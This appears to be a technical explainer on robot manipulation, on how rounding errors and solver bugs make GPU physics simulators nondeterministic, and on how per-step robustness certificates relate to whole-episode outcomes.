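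The new version uses a force sensor at the wrist to work out where the peg is touching. A contact force produces a torque that depends on its distance from the sensor, so the controller can search for points on the peg's surface where contact would produce the measured force and torque. It then reduces its search movements straight into or away from the obstacle, and shifts the search in the direction from the contact point toward the peg's tip.

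Kamireddypalli and colleagues first gave the controller wrong hole positions in simulation, with ten attempts at each level of error. They used rectangular, elliptical and arch-shaped pegs. Success fell as the position error grew, with or without the contact information. Averaged over all errors and shapes, the ordinary controller succeeded in 13.5% of attempts and the one with contact information in 65.6%. Most of the gain came from limiting movement along the line of contact, which raised success to 59.0% on its own. Results were almost the same with a second planning method, where success rose from 15.8% to 66.7%.

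On a real robot arm, the ordinary controller inserted the peg in 16 of 30 attempts and the new one in 27 of 30. If the two were equally good, a gap this large would appear in about three of every thousand such comparisons. These trials had only the usual sensing errors, so the detailed relationship between position error and success comes from the simulation.

### A box that slips and a grip that fails

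Longer tasks can fail because of small errors even when the final goal has a wide tolerance. In *Physics-Driven Data Generation for Contact-Rich Manipulation via Trajectory Optimization*, Yang, Suh and colleagues (2025) trained policies that use two robot arms to turn over a 30 cm box on a table. The task counts as a success if the box finishes within 10 cm and about 11 degrees of the target. But the arms have to touch and release the box repeatedly, and a small error in position can make an arm miss it.

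A policy trained on 24 human demonstrations succeeded in 6 of 23 attempts with real robot arms. The arms often drifted slightly from the demonstrated movement, ran into the box and got stuck on its surface. At other times the box slid while the arms were rolling it, and the policy couldn't recover from a situation the demonstrations had never included. Most of the successes needed only one or two rotations, which gave the arms fewer chances to miss a contact.

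Yang and colleagues then used a simulator to turn the same demonstrations into many new ones. They varied the box's size, weight, friction and starting position, and adjusted the arms' movement to suit each case. A policy trained on 500 of these succeeded in 17 of 23 attempts on the real arms, and one trained on 1,000 succeeded in 16. These policies also let the box slip sometimes, but they could stop it by holding the opposite side more firmly with the other arm. Some of the remaining failures came from parts of the arms whose shape the simulator had left out.

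The outcome of a grasp also depends on the object's shape. In experiments for *A Fast Stochastic Contact Model for Planar Pushing and Grasping*, a two-fingered robot hand closed on rectangular objects from 600 starting positions and on a butterfly-shaped object from 900. For the rectangles, the final positions matched the paper's simulation well. The butterfly's curved sides allowed many unstable grips. As the fingers squeezed harder, the object and fingers stored elastic energy, which could suddenly send the object flying out of the hand. The simulation assumed slow movement, so it predicted a stable grip or a jam in many of these cases. The trials show that a grip can fail abruptly on one shape and work predictably on another, but they don't measure how much two identical grasps would differ, because the experiments deliberately varied the starting positions.

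### Movements that absorb errors

Pushing with a single rod is unstable even on a perfectly uniform surface. Suppose the rod moves north and touches the block slightly west of its centre of friction, the point where the friction forces balance. The push turns the block clockwise, which moves the centre further east of the rod's path, so the block turns even more easily. The small sideways error grows until the block swings off the rod or comes to rest against it at a new angle.

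A flat pusher can prevent this because it touches the block at two or more points, and the contact on one side resists a turn toward that side. Stüber, Zito and Stolkin (2019), in *Let's Push Things Forward*, describe how Lynch and Mason worked out which pushes with a flat pusher keep an object from slipping or losing contact. While this holds, the object moves exactly as the pusher does, so small differences in the friction under it don't affect its path. Lynch and Mason could therefore plan its route by stringing together such pushes.

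Two separate fingers can also correct an existing error in an object's position. *A Fast Stochastic Contact Model for Planar Pushing and Grasping* simulates two fingers, 10 cm apart, pushing a disc with a radius of 5.25 cm. Over a push of about 26 cm, the disc settles between the fingers from many different starting positions. Increasing the variance in friction twentyfold made the disc's paths visibly more erratic, but changed the range of starting positions that led to a centred disc by less than 5%. For the friction values tested, the robot therefore didn't need to know the friction to centre the disc.

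Johnson, King and Srinivasa (2016), in *Convergent Planning*, made a robot look for such movements automatically. For each candidate push, the planner simulates several copies of the scene with slightly different starting positions and measures

E = (average distance between the copies and the original at the end) / (the same distance at the start).

Differences shrink if E is below one and grow if it is above one. Unlike the Lyapunov exponent, E describes a particular movement and differences of a realistic size. The planner builds a sequence of pushes, favoring those that lead toward the goal with a low E.

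In one simulated comparison, a robot hand had to push a small box into a circle with a radius of 10 cm, starting with position errors of about 1 cm. One plan increased the errors to about 11 cm (E = 11.14), more than the circle's radius, and only 5% of the copies reached the circle. Another plan nearly doubled the errors (E = 1.84), but all of its copies reached the circle because 2 cm is well within its radius. A push can therefore be unstable and still reliable if it ends before the error exceeds what the task allows.

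Pushes that shrink errors at every moment were much harder to find. Johnson and colleagues searched for a complete plan of this kind 100 times, for up to eight minutes each, and found none. They also ran 11 ordinary plans on a real robot arm, ten times each. Among nine of the plans, those with a lower E generally succeeded more often. The other two didn't fit this pattern, which they traced to unrealistic behaviour in the simulator used to calculate E.

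*Robust Physics-Based Manipulation by Interleaving Open and Closed-Loop Execution* (2021) builds on this work by measuring sensitivity to errors in the physics model as well as in the starting position. Because many tasks may have no plan that absorbs every error, the paper's planner divides a task into parts. The robot carries out the robust parts without feedback, but during the sensitive parts it repeatedly checks where the objects are and replans its next movement.

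## Can rounding error alone change a simulated episode?

Two real pushes never start under exactly the same conditions, if only because the first slightly polishes the surface. Two simulated runs can start from the same numbers and use the same motor commands, but still end differently, because a computer rounds the result of almost every calculation and may not round the same way each time.

### From a rounded sum to a different landing

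Simulators store numbers in double precision, with about 16 significant digits, or in single precision, with about 7. Each addition rounds its result, so the order of the additions can change the sum. In double precision, adding 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 from left to right gives 0.6000000000000001, while adding 0.2 and 0.3 first gives 0.6.

A physics simulator does many such sums at every step, for example to combine the forces from all the contacts on a body. A single-threaded program always adds the numbers in the same order. A graphics processor (GPU) shares the work among thousands of threads, and each thread may add its part to a common total as soon as it finishes. This order can vary from run to run, and then the last digits of the total vary too. MuJoCo's documentation gives this as the reason MuJoCo Warp, a version of the simulator for NVIDIA GPUs, doesn't repeat its results exactly. MuJoCo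 Warp also uses single precision, whereas ordinary MuJoCo uses double by default.

Chaotic motion amplifies rounding errors like any other small difference. Under the Dreamer V3 policy on Walker Walk, where λ was 0.1614 per step, a single-precision rounding error of about 6 × 10⁻⁸ would reach size one after roughly 103 steps. A double-precision error of about 10⁻¹⁶ would take roughly 228 steps, still well within a 1,000-step episode.

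The contact solver can enlarge a rounding difference much faster than that. Most simulators start with a guess for the contact forces and improve it repeatedly. Suppose the solver stops once an iteration changes the forces by less than one part in a million. If the change is just below this limit in one run and just above it in the other, the second run does an extra iteration. A difference in the last digit can then grow to almost one part in a million within a single time step.

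Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *GPUSimBench*, suggest that rounding can also change the order in which a solver handles contacts and which contacts it treats as active. This is their interpretation of how such solvers work, not something they traced through individual runs. The size of the effect depends on the solver. According to MuJoCo's *Simulation* page, its contact problem has a single best solution, so the solver's first guess makes no perceptible difference if the solver converges. The guess matters much more if the solver runs out of iterations, which can happen when users cap them for speed.

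A slight difference in the forces may change which corner of a falling object lands first, and the simulated motions then diverge, as they do when real objects make contact.

### Determinism and sensitivity

A simulator is deterministic if two runs from the same inputs agree to the last bit. A deterministic simulator can still amplify small differences between inputs. For example, a computer iterating x → 3.9x(1−x) from 0.2 will produce the same sequence every time, but starting one millionth higher leads to unrelated values after about 28 steps. Conversely, a simulator that rounds differently in every run could still stop a sliding block in almost exactly the same place each time.

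Running an episode twice on a deterministic simulator therefore doesn't show how sensitive the episode is to small changes. An experimenter has to change something, as Young and Pugeault did with the walker's torso angle. On a nondeterministic simulator, rounding differs slightly from run to run, so repeating the episode already tests its sensitivity.

The documentation for common simulators describes different degrees of determinism. MuJoCo's *Simulation* page describes its simulations as deterministic. The documentation for Gymnasium, a library of standard control tasks, says MuJoCo's exact behaviour changes slightly between versions because the order of its calculations changes. Isaac Lab, a robot-training simulator built on NVIDIA's PhysX physics engine, has a page titled *Reproducibility and Determinism*.

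| Simulation | Identical results from identical inputs? | Exceptions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MuJoCo | Yes | Results can change with the MuJoCo version |
| MuJoCo Warp (version 3.5.0) on a GPU | No | The same code is deterministic on an ordinary processor |
| Isaac Lab, rigid bodies and jointed robots | Yes, with the same hardware and software version | Results can change with the hardware |
| Isaac Lab, cloth and soft bodies | No guarantee | |

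"Identical inputs" must include the solver's *warm start* as well as positions and velocities. The warm start is MuJoCo's first guess at each step, taken from the previous step's accelerations. If a user saves a state in the middle of an episode and restores it without the warm start, the solver begins from a different guess. The effect on one step is negligible, but according to the same documentation page that promises determinism, many systems amplify small differences exponentially, "quickly leading to divergent trajectories".

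Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy*, measured both properties with SimuGuard, a tool that records every physics step of an episode and can replay the recorded commands without the policy. They tested it on LIBERO, a set of robot-arm tasks that runs on MuJoCo. LIBERO's own software rewrites the warm start between steps, so SimuGuard has to record the warm start too. All 400 replays that used the recorded warm starts matched the original episodes exactly, while none of the 33 replays without them did.

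PhysX keeps an internal record of existing contacts that users can't restore. When Zhou and colleagues restored a saved state during contact in SAPIEN, a simulator built on PhysX, the new trajectory ended up millimetres to centimetres from the original. In Isaac Sim, the software underneath Isaac Lab, the gap was 0.2 to 1 mm after 500 steps. The engine is therefore noticeably sensitive to a missing piece of its internal state, but it is deterministic from a fresh start. Replays from the first step of the episode were exact, and in SAPIEN they reproduced 96 failed episodes, 2.42 million steps in total, down to the last bit.

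### Sixteen identical collisions

*GPUSimBench* compares seven GPU simulators on one collision. A 178-gram steel ball with a radius of 1.75 cm rolls down a 20-degree wooden slope and hits 27 wooden cubes, stacked three wide, three deep and three high. Each cube is 2 cm wide and weighs 5 grams. Zhang and colleagues simulated 16 copies of the scene side by side, recorded where the cubes were after five seconds, and repeated the run ten times. All copies started identically, with every deliberate source of randomness switched off.

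To compare two copies, they pair each cube in one with a cube in the other and choose the pairing with the smallest average distance:

W = min over all pairings of (1/27) · Σ ‖xᵢ − yᵢ‖,

where xᵢ and yᵢ are the horizontal positions of the two cubes in pair i. This is an *earth mover's distance*, the average distance one would have to move the cubes to turn one arrangement into the other. If two cubes lie at 0 and 10 cm along a line in one copy and at 1 and 12 cm in the other, the best pairing moves them by 1 and 2 cm, so W is 1.5 cm. The measure ignores height and doesn't distinguish between cubes, so two cubes that swap places leave it at zero.

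To measure the variation between runs, Zhang and colleagues pool the 432 cube positions from all 16 copies of each run and compare the pools in the same way. They also built the scene in a laboratory, measured the friction and bounciness of the materials, and ran 16 real trials. The last column of the table gives the distance between the pooled simulated positions and the pooled real ones.

| Simulator | Between copies in one run (cm) | Between runs (cm) | From the real trials (cm) |
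| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Isaac Lab | 4.21 | 0.00 | 5.40 |
| ManiSkill | 4.76 | 0.00 | 2.52 |
| Genesis | 0.00 | 0.00 | 4.78 |
| MJX | 0.00 | 0.00 | 3.97 |
| Madrona | 32.53 | 11.47 | 211.60 |
| MuJoCo Warp | 4.55 | 2.15 | 4.23 |
| MuJoCo Playground | 0.00 | 1.39 | 3.38 |

Zhang and colleagues sort these results into four regimes. In Isaac Lab and ManiSkill, the copies within a run differ from one another, but the next run gives the same set of results. In Genesis and MJX, all copies agree, both within a run and between runs. In Madrona and MuJoCo Warp, the copies differ within a run, and the results also change from run to run. In MuJoCo Playground, the copies within a run agree, but the next run gives a different result.

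Isaac Lab is both repeatable and sensitive. Repeated runs give the same result, as documented for rigid bodies on the same hardware. But the cubes in two copies of the simulation that start identically end up an average of 4.21 cm apart, more than twice the width of a cube. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to PhysX adding numbers in a different order for different copies. If each copy uses the same order in every run, it will also produce the same result every time.

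The zeros for Genesis and MJX are easy to misread as robustness. If every copy does the same calculations in the same order, nothing ever disturbs the cubes, so the test can't reveal how they would respond to a disturbance. A ball hitting a stack of cubes probably amplifies small differences in these simulators too, but showing that would require changing the starting position slightly. (A zero also means only that the distance rounds to 0.00 cm, so it doesn't prove that the runs match to the last bit.)

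The two variability columns aren't directly comparable because pooling 16 copies evens out some of their variation. The difference between runs would tend to be smaller even if every copy were equally unpredictable. Madrona's large values have a different cause from the others. Its cubes had too little friction and kept sliding, which put them more than two metres from where the real cubes stopped.

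In this test, a more repeatable simulator wasn't necessarily more realistic. ManiSkill came closest to the real trials although its copies varied by 4.76 cm, while Genesis produced identical copies but was almost twice as far off. Zhang and colleagues don't report how much the 16 real trials differed from one another, so we can't tell whether rounding spreads the simulated cubes more or less than small physical differences spread real ones. They also tested only one GPU and one contact scene, and other hardware or software versions could change how much a simulator's copies vary.

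### Dropping the same soft object twice

A single collision can't show how common such sensitivity is. In *PhysLDM*, Zhang, Xu and Pan (2026) used 300 scenes to test how closely repeated runs of StiffGIPC, a GPU simulator for deformable bodies, agreed. They had used the simulator to generate training data for a neural network that predicts the motion of soft objects.

They first dropped a soft tennis racket onto the ground five times from byte-identical inputs. After the first step, points on the racket differed by at most 0.02 mm between runs. Just before impact, the largest difference was 3% of the racket's size, mostly in the strings, while the centres of mass were within 1 mm. After impact, the runs separated quickly. By the end, the largest difference at any point on the racket ranged from 10% to 51% of its size across the ten pairs of runs, with a median of 21%. In the most extreme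 case, a point was 442 mm from its position in another run.

Next, they rotated the racket slightly before dropping it. The rotations ranged from 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻² radians, which would move the end of a one-metre racket by between 10 nanometres and 1 centimetre. The final differences were about equally large for all these rotations. The simulator's rounding noise already moved parts of the racket by up to 0.02 mm, so it could have hidden the effect of the smallest rotations. But even the largest rotation caused no more divergence than rounding alone.

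Zhang, Xu and Pan call this "the signature of chaotic dynamics". They explain that the racket can come to rest in several poses, and even the smallest disturbance can change which one it ends up in. Nearby runs stop separating once the racket comes to rest, as with a tossed coin, while those of a chaotic walker keep separating for as long as it walks.

For the larger test, the researchers ran each of the 300 scenes twice from byte-identical inputs. Each scene dropped a soft object about a metre across from a height of roughly one metre, and the object's stiffness and sideways speed varied between scenes. The median difference between the two runs at the last frame, just over a second later, was 1.0 mm. But in 71 scenes (23.7%) the difference was more than 1% of the object's size, or about a centimetre. It exceeded 5% in 23 scenes and 10% in four, and the largest was 35%. In all the scenes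 that diverged, the two runs agreed to within a millimetre until the object touched the ground.

The rounding noise therefore died out in most scenes but grew in a substantial minority. The true share of sensitive scenes may be higher than 23.7%, because two runs can agree by luck. If an object is equally likely to settle in either of two poses, half of all pairs of runs will end in the same one. Zhang, Xu and Pan report that thin, branching and hollowed shapes diverged more often than compact ones. These figures come from soft bodies in one simulator, so they don't give a rate for rigid robots and objects.

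One of the objects, a soft key, fell over in a different direction in each run. In a scene this sensitive, an average over possible outcomes can describe something that never happens. A network trained to give a single best prediction placed the key between the two final positions, where neither run had left it. A network trained to produce a range of possible outcomes made eight predictions, some on each side.

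### A can that flies out of its basket

In these tests, the physics amplified tiny arithmetic errors. Zhou and colleagues found cases in which the simulator itself produced a large error, using RoboTwin 2.0, a benchmark in which simulated robot arms handle household objects. In one episode, a policy called LingBot-VA puts a 10-gram can into a basket and lets go. The can's speed then jumps from 0.2 to 22 m/s within a single 4-millisecond step, with no part of the robot touching it. The can flies out of the basket, and the benchmark records a failure by the policy.

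The cause lies in how PhysX measures the distance between two shapes. It divides the can and the basket into small convex pieces and looks for the closest points of each pair. On the way, it builds triangles and discards any that seem too thin to use safely. Version 5.3.1 discards a triangle with corners a, b and c if

|ab × ac|² ≤ 2⁻²³ ≈ 1.19 × 10⁻⁷,

with lengths in metres. The threshold is the gap between 1 and the next larger single-precision number, and it stays the same however small the shapes are. A right-angled triangle with two sides of 1.8 cm gives (0.018 × 0.018)² ≈ 1.05 × 10⁻⁷, so PhysX discards it, although there is nothing wrong with its shape.

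The search then ends early and can return points that aren't the closest. From these points, PhysX may pick the wrong face of a thin piece and report the gap plus the piece's thickness as an overlap. For the can, it reported a 27.5 mm overlap between two pieces that were 21 mm apart. The solver tries to remove any overlap within one 4 ms step, which requires a speed of about 5.4 m/s for the median false overlap in this task, 21.5 mm.

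To see how such ejections affected the results, Zhou and colleagues replayed the recorded commands from 21 failed episodes of this task, changing one setting 0.1 seconds before the first ejection. Each replay matched the original exactly until that change. Of the 21 episodes, 18 succeeded when the speed at which PhysX separates overlapping bodies was limited to 1 m/s, 14 when the can was ten times heavier, and 12 when the solver ran more iterations.

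A more cautious test applied the speed limit only to the ejected object and only for 0.3 seconds. Across the five tasks where most of the ejections occurred, 21 of 40 failures with an ejection became successes. But 10 of 19 successes with an ejection became failures, partly because a can that flies up may fall back into the basket. The same brief limit changed none of the outcomes in 133 control episodes without an ejection. This shows that the limit is harmless in ordinary contact, but not that those episodes would have the same outcomes under other small changes, because the limit does little unless the simulator reports a deep overlap.

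### Telling sensitivity from solver error

A more accurate simulator will still amplify small differences in a truly sensitive collision, but correcting a solver error should remove its effects. By this test, the can's ejection was the result of an error. PhysX 5.4.0 uses a much smaller threshold, 2⁻⁴⁶. When Zhou and colleagues ran it on the positions from 20 false contacts, it detected none of them, and it still found four real contacts at their correct depth.

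They then changed only this threshold in RoboTwin's simulator and ran new episodes of the five tasks. LingBot-VA's successes rose from 89 to 98 out of 100, and episodes with an ejection fell from 12 to zero. On 39 other tasks, it had 721 successes out of 780 before the correction and 719 after.

The two effects can also combine. PhysX reuses information from earlier steps to speed up its distance calculation, and some of the false contacts appear only with a particular history. In nine episodes, Zhou and colleagues cleared this stored information just before the ejection by writing the can's position back unchanged. This prevented the ejection in six of them, even though it changed nothing physical.

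The corrected threshold doesn't prevent every violent separation. In one test scene, a heavy cube lands on a light one and they overlap by up to 32 mm. Because the overlap is real, the new threshold makes no difference, and PhysX throws the light cube out at 63 m/s, nearly five times the highest speed it could have gained by falling. MuJoCo removes overlaps more gradually and showed no such error in this scene. In robot benchmarks that use MuJoCo, Zhou and colleagues found unexplained jumps in 2 of 400 LIBERO episodes and 5 of 300 RoboCasa episodes, all slower than 1.6 m/s. They also found false contacts in PhysX's GPU version, whose cause they haven't yet found.

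The soft racket is harder to classify. A real racket can also land on different edges and come to rest in different poses, so the simulated racket's sensitivity is physically plausible. But nobody dropped a real one for comparison, so the simulated racket could be more or less sensitive than a real one.

### Failure rates and certificates tested in simulation

If rounding only changes which starts lead to a failure, the failure rate over many starts can stay almost the same even though individual results are unreliable. A solver error, however, can change the rate itself. On the five container tasks, LingBot-VA's measured success rate in RoboTwin was 83.1%. Zhou and colleagues estimated that the rate could be anywhere from 75.8% to 98.5%, depending on how the episodes with an ejection would otherwise have ended.

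Such errors can also change which policy looks best. In the original simulator, the policy HyVLA came first of five, with 90 successes out of 100. In the corrected simulator it came fourth, with 94, and it also came fourth on a real robot. These results are weak evidence for the exact order, because the top four policies were within eight successes in the original simulator and within four in the corrected one. In 200 further episodes with the corrected threshold, HyVLA succeeded 196 times, the same rate as LingBot-VA's 98 out of 100.

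If the policy and the simulator are both deterministic, every run from the same start gives the same result, so estimating the failure rate requires many different starts. On a nondeterministic simulator, some runs from the same start can fail while others succeed, so a single start can have its own failure rate.

A per-step certificate covers only the policy's action, not false contacts or rounding in the simulated physics. To test whether certified errors affect the outcome, an engineer might run each episode with and without sensor error and count the pairs that end differently. Suppose 8 of 100 pairs do. If the simulator is nondeterministic, 7 of 100 pairs run entirely without sensor error might also end differently, so the sensor error may have added almost nothing. Without comparing these error-free runs, the engineer would blame the policy for the effects of rounding.

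On a deterministic simulator, two runs without sensor error always agree, so all 8 changes would come from the sensor error. But a change in the last digit of the starting position might have altered just as many outcomes. A useful baseline is therefore to repeat the runs with a change far smaller than any real sensor error, such as the 10⁻⁸-radian rotation of the racket. If this tiny change alters as many outcomes as the certified error does, tightening the certificate is unlikely to help, because the motion amplifies much smaller differences too.

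## How much does a per-step guarantee say about the outcome?

In one case, a per-step certificate guarantees the outcome of the whole episode, even if the motion is chaotic. In this case, the policy and the physics must be deterministic, only the observations may contain errors, and the policy must choose from a short list of actions. The certificate must also prove that no allowed error changes the chosen action at any state of the error-free episode.

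An episode with sensor errors starts in the same state s(0) as the error-free one. The certificate at s(0) guarantees the same first action, so the physics produces the same next state s(1). The certificate at s(1) guarantees the same second action, and so on to the last step. The two episodes are therefore identical and earn the same total reward. This holds even if the Lyapunov exponent is large, because the exponent describes how fast a gap between two trajectories grows, and here the gap is exactly zero.

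*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* applies this argument to Pong. In its tests, the certificate covered 100% of the actions, so it also guarantees the total reward from the starting conditions tested. Other starting conditions lead through states that the tests didn't cover, and there are too many to check them all.

The argument still holds under random physics if the random events are independent of the observations. It then applies to each possible sequence of events, as long as the certificate holds at the states that sequence leads to. In a deterministic game, a policy could memorise a winning sequence of actions and ignore its observations, so observation errors of any size wouldn't affect it. Kumar and colleagues ruled out this trivial solution in their Atari experiments by using versions of the games that randomly disturb the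 player's actions.

The proof holds only up to the first state without a certificate. If two actions are possible there, the proof must cover both, and each leads to new states that need their own certificates. With n such states and m possible actions at each, there are mⁿ episodes to check. (The Pong paper prints this as nᵐ.) Twenty states with two actions each give about a million episodes, and a hundred give about 10³⁰. Coverage also falls as episodes get longer. If each state independently had a 99.9% chance of being certified, only about 37% of 1,000-step episodes would be certified at every step.

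A gap in the proof doesn't mean the outcome changes. As Kumar and colleagues point out, a Pong player's moves matter most when the ball is close and approaching. A wrong move while the ball is flying away may have no effect on the score.

### How small changes add up

With continuous actions, a sensor error usually changes every command slightly, so the two episodes separate at the first step. Let b be the displacement in the state that one step's permitted change in action can cause. It depends on η, the certified bound on that change, and on how strongly the motors move the body in one step. Each step adds a new displacement, while the earlier ones keep growing by a factor of e^λ per step. After T steps, the typical total is

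b + b·e^λ + … + b·e^(λ(T−1)) = b·(e^(λT) − 1) / (e^λ − 1).

With b = 0.001 and λ = 0.16, close to the exponent that Young and Pugeault measured on Walker Walk, the total is 0.02 after 10 steps, 0.14 after 20 and about 1 after 32. By then, two walkers could be at unrelated points in their stride. Making b ten times smaller would postpone this by only 14 steps.

Even if all later readings were perfect, an error at the start would have to be smaller than about 3 × 10⁻⁷⁰ to stay below 1 for 1,000 steps. A simulator's rounding error is far larger than that.

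The result is very different if λ is zero or negative. The following table uses b = 0.001, and "saturated" means the difference has grown as large as the motion.

| λ per step | After 10 steps | After 100 steps | After 1,000 steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −0.1 | 0.007 | 0.011 | 0.011 |
| 0 | 0.010 | 0.10 | 1.0 |
| 0.01 | 0.010 | 0.17 | Saturated |
| 0.16 | 0.023 | Saturated | Saturated |

These are growth estimates, not worst-case bounds, because λ is only a long-run average. Displacements in opposite directions may also partly cancel. A strict bound has to replace e^λ with the largest growth factor at any state. For the map x → 3.9x(1−x), that factor is 3.9, whereas e^λ is only about 1.6. With b = 0.001, the estimate reaches 1 after about 13 steps, but the strict bound already exceeds the map's range at the sixth step. If a tiny difference can decide whether a foot lands on a stair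 or misses it, no finite growth factor exists, so this method gives no strict bound.

For stable motion, a strict bound can be useful. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, use a definition of stability in which the effect of every disturbance fades exponentially. A change of size η in one command may shift the state by at most C·η at the next step, then C·ρ·η, C·ρ²·η and so on, where C is a constant and ρ is less than one. If every command is off by up to η, the state is never off by more than

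C·η / (1 − ρ).

With C = 2 and ρ = 0.9, this is 20η, however long the episode lasts. A per-step certificate then guarantees a great deal about the outcome, but it requires first proving that the closed loop is stable in this sense. The Pong paper leaves total-reward certificates for continuous actions to future work for a similar reason. They would require bounding how a changed action affects the reward, which is difficult when the physics is complicated.

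### When later steps count less

If two episodes separate late, discounting later rewards by a factor γ per step hides much of the difference. Wang, Herbert and Gao (2023), in *Fractal Landscapes in Policy Optimization*, worked out how much protection this gives. Their theorem on small changes in a policy's parameters has a counterpart for small changes in the starting state. Both assume deterministic policies in a bounded space of states, with physics and costs that have no jumps. Let V(s) be the total discounted cost of an endless episode that starts in s. If λ is larger than −ln γ, then for a nearby start s′ at a distance δ,

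|V(s′) − V(s)| ≤ C·δ^α, with α = −ln γ / λ.

A function with such a bound is called *Hölder continuous* with exponent α. Because α is less than one here, the bound shrinks more slowly than the error.

The proof splits the episode at step T* = (1/λ)·ln(1/δ), when the two runs are about one unit apart. Before T*, the discounted cost difference at step t is at most roughly δ·e^(λt)·γ^t. This bound grows with t because λ exceeds −ln γ, so the last term, δ·e^(λT*)·γ^(T*) = γ^(T*), dominates the sum. After T*, the costs may differ by their full range at every step, but discounting limits the sum of these differences to a constant times γ^(T*) too. Since γ^(T*) = δ^α, the total difference is at most a constant times δ^α.

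On Walker Walk with γ = 0.99, where α is about 0.06, halving the bound would require an error about 68,000 times smaller. Discounting takes 69 steps to halve a reward's weight, so the runs would have to separate 69 steps later than before, and a difference grows by a factor of about 68,000 in that time.

Wang and colleagues show with an example that α can't be any larger in general. The state is a number between −1 and 1, and the policy multiplies it by θ > 1 at every step until it reaches either end of the range, where it stays. The cost at each step is the distance from zero, and λ is ln θ. A run that starts at exactly zero stays there and has zero total cost. With θ = 1.175 and γ = 0.99, a run that starts at one millionth has a total discounted cost of at least 42 out of a possible 100, and one that starts at one trillionth still has a total of at least 17.

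The runs in this example separate because of a single unstable point, not chaos, and two runs that start at 0.1 and 0.2 both end at 1. The theorem also gives only an upper bound on the change in cost. If the cost is the same in every state, the total can't change, however fast the runs separate. The bound is tight only if the two runs keep incurring different costs.

Wang and colleagues also note that the total is a smooth function if the episode has a finite length and the physics is differentiable. Benchmark episodes are finite, but over 1,000 steps with λ = 0.1614 and γ = 0.99, the slope of that function could exceed 10⁶⁵. A slope that steep would describe the effect only of errors far too small to matter in practice.

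To test the theory, the researchers drew random policy parameters and measured how the cost varied nearby. If the cost is smooth, its variance should grow with the square of the distance sampled around those parameters, giving a slope of 2 on a logarithmic plot. The measured slope for an inverted pendulum was 1.98. For the acrobot, a double pendulum known for chaotic motion, they estimated an α of only 0.43 with γ = 0.9. The cost of a one-legged hopper followed almost a straight line at γ = 0.8 but became extremely jagged at γ = 0.99. The policies were untrained, so the measurements support the effect of discounting but don't show how rough the cost is around a good gait.

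### Noise in the actions

So far, the policy has been deterministic. Per-step guarantees are much more informative if it adds random noise to its commands. Suppose it computes a mean command and adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each motor's command. A sensor error can shift the mean by at most η, in Euclidean distance across all the motors, without changing σ.

The *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence* measures how much two probability distributions differ by averaging the logarithm of the ratio between their probabilities. For two Gaussians with the same standard deviation σ and means η apart, it is η²/(2σ²). The probability of a whole episode is the product of the probabilities of its actions and of the physical response to each one. When we divide the episode's probability with sensor errors by its probability without them, the physical response terms cancel, because the same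 action in the same state has the same effect in both cases. Only the action probabilities remain, so if sensor errors shift the mean action by at most η at each step, the divergence over T steps is at most T·η²/(2σ²).

A standard result called Pinsker's inequality converts this into a bound on any event, such as a fall:

| P(fall with errors) − P(fall without errors) | ≤ √(KL/2) ≤ (η/2σ)·√T.

If η is 1% of σ and the episode lasts 1,000 steps, the probability of a fall changes by at most 0.16. A walker that falls in 5% of episodes without sensor errors falls in at most 21% with them. The bound doesn't depend on the exponent λ, so it holds however chaotic the walk is. If η is 10% of σ, the bound is 1.58, which is useless because no probability can change by more than 1.

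Because of chaos, two walkers with the same random noise but different sensor errors may still soon be at unrelated points of their stride, and one may fall while the other doesn't. But the noise already produces a wide range of walks, and a shift in the mean that is tiny compared with the noise hardly changes how common each kind is. The certificate therefore bounds the failure rate but can't be used to predict which episodes fail.

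Published certificates are still far too loose for this calculation. Albool and Shoukry's HalfCheetah controller had a proven half-width of 0.0455 per motor, or up to 0.11 across all six. For 0.11 to be 1% of the noise's standard deviation, that standard deviation would have to be 11, but the motors only accept commands between −1 and 1. With a more practical standard deviation of 0.1, η would have to be about 0.001. The bound also requires the noise to stay on when the robot is in use, so it doesn't apply if engineers train with noise and then deploy only the mean command.

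*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* proves a related bound on discounted reward, which doesn't depend on λ either. The greatest possible loss is the largest total variation distance between the policy's action probabilities at any one state, multiplied by

2·(1 + γ/(1−γ)²)·R,

where R is the largest reward for one step. At γ = 0.99, the multiplier is about 19,800R. If rewards are never negative, the total can't exceed 100R, so the bound is informative only when the distance is below about 0.5%. For Gaussian noise, that corresponds to a shift in the mean of about 1.3% of σ. Both calculations therefore require the certified change to be roughly a hundredth of the noise.

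Noise also makes the expected reward a smoother function of the policy. *Mollification Effects of Policy Gradient Methods* (Wang, Herbert and Gao, 2024) compares this to heat spreading through a material, with the variance of the noise corresponding to time. Heat flow soon evens out sharp differences between nearby temperatures, while broad warm and cool regions last much longer. Similarly, if the reward rises and falls every w units of action, Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ reduces the height of the ripples by a factor of exp(−2π²σ²/w²). The ripples practically disappear when σ equals w, but keep 82% of their height when σ is a tenth of w.

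Smoothing the function changes the task, because the robot must now cope with its own noise. In an experiment that taught a hopper to stand, training failed with too little noise because the reward remained jagged, and with too much because averaging erased the narrow region of good policies.

### Certificates for the whole episode

Kumar and colleagues put the noise in the observations instead and certified the outcome directly. Their policy adds fresh Gaussian noise of spread σ to each observation and then acts on the result. Let B be the combined Euclidean length of all the sensor errors in the episode. If the policy succeeds with probability p without sensor errors, then with them it succeeds with probability at least

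Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ ),

where Φ converts a number of standard deviations on the bell curve into a probability. An error of length ε at every one of T steps gives B = ε·√T.

The proof is hard mainly because an attacker can watch the robot and adapt each error to what has happened so far. The researchers show that no such strategy can lower the success probability more than a worst case in which the attacker uses the entire budget B on one sensor at the first step. The calculation then reduces to comparing two bell curves whose centres are B apart. The researchers also show that the bound is tight by constructing a one-step game, decided by whether a single noisy reading is above a threshold, in which the success probability falls exactly this far. A better guarantee would therefore have to use some knowledge of the task.

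Suppose a walker stays upright in 99% of episodes with σ = 0.2. A single error of 0.05 would leave a guarantee of 98%. With an error at each of 1,000 steps, the guarantee would be 98.5% for errors of 0.001, 77% for errors of 0.01, and practically zero for errors of 0.05. The combined error grows with the square root of the number of steps. This is much slower than exponential growth, but it still severely weakens the guarantee over a long episode.

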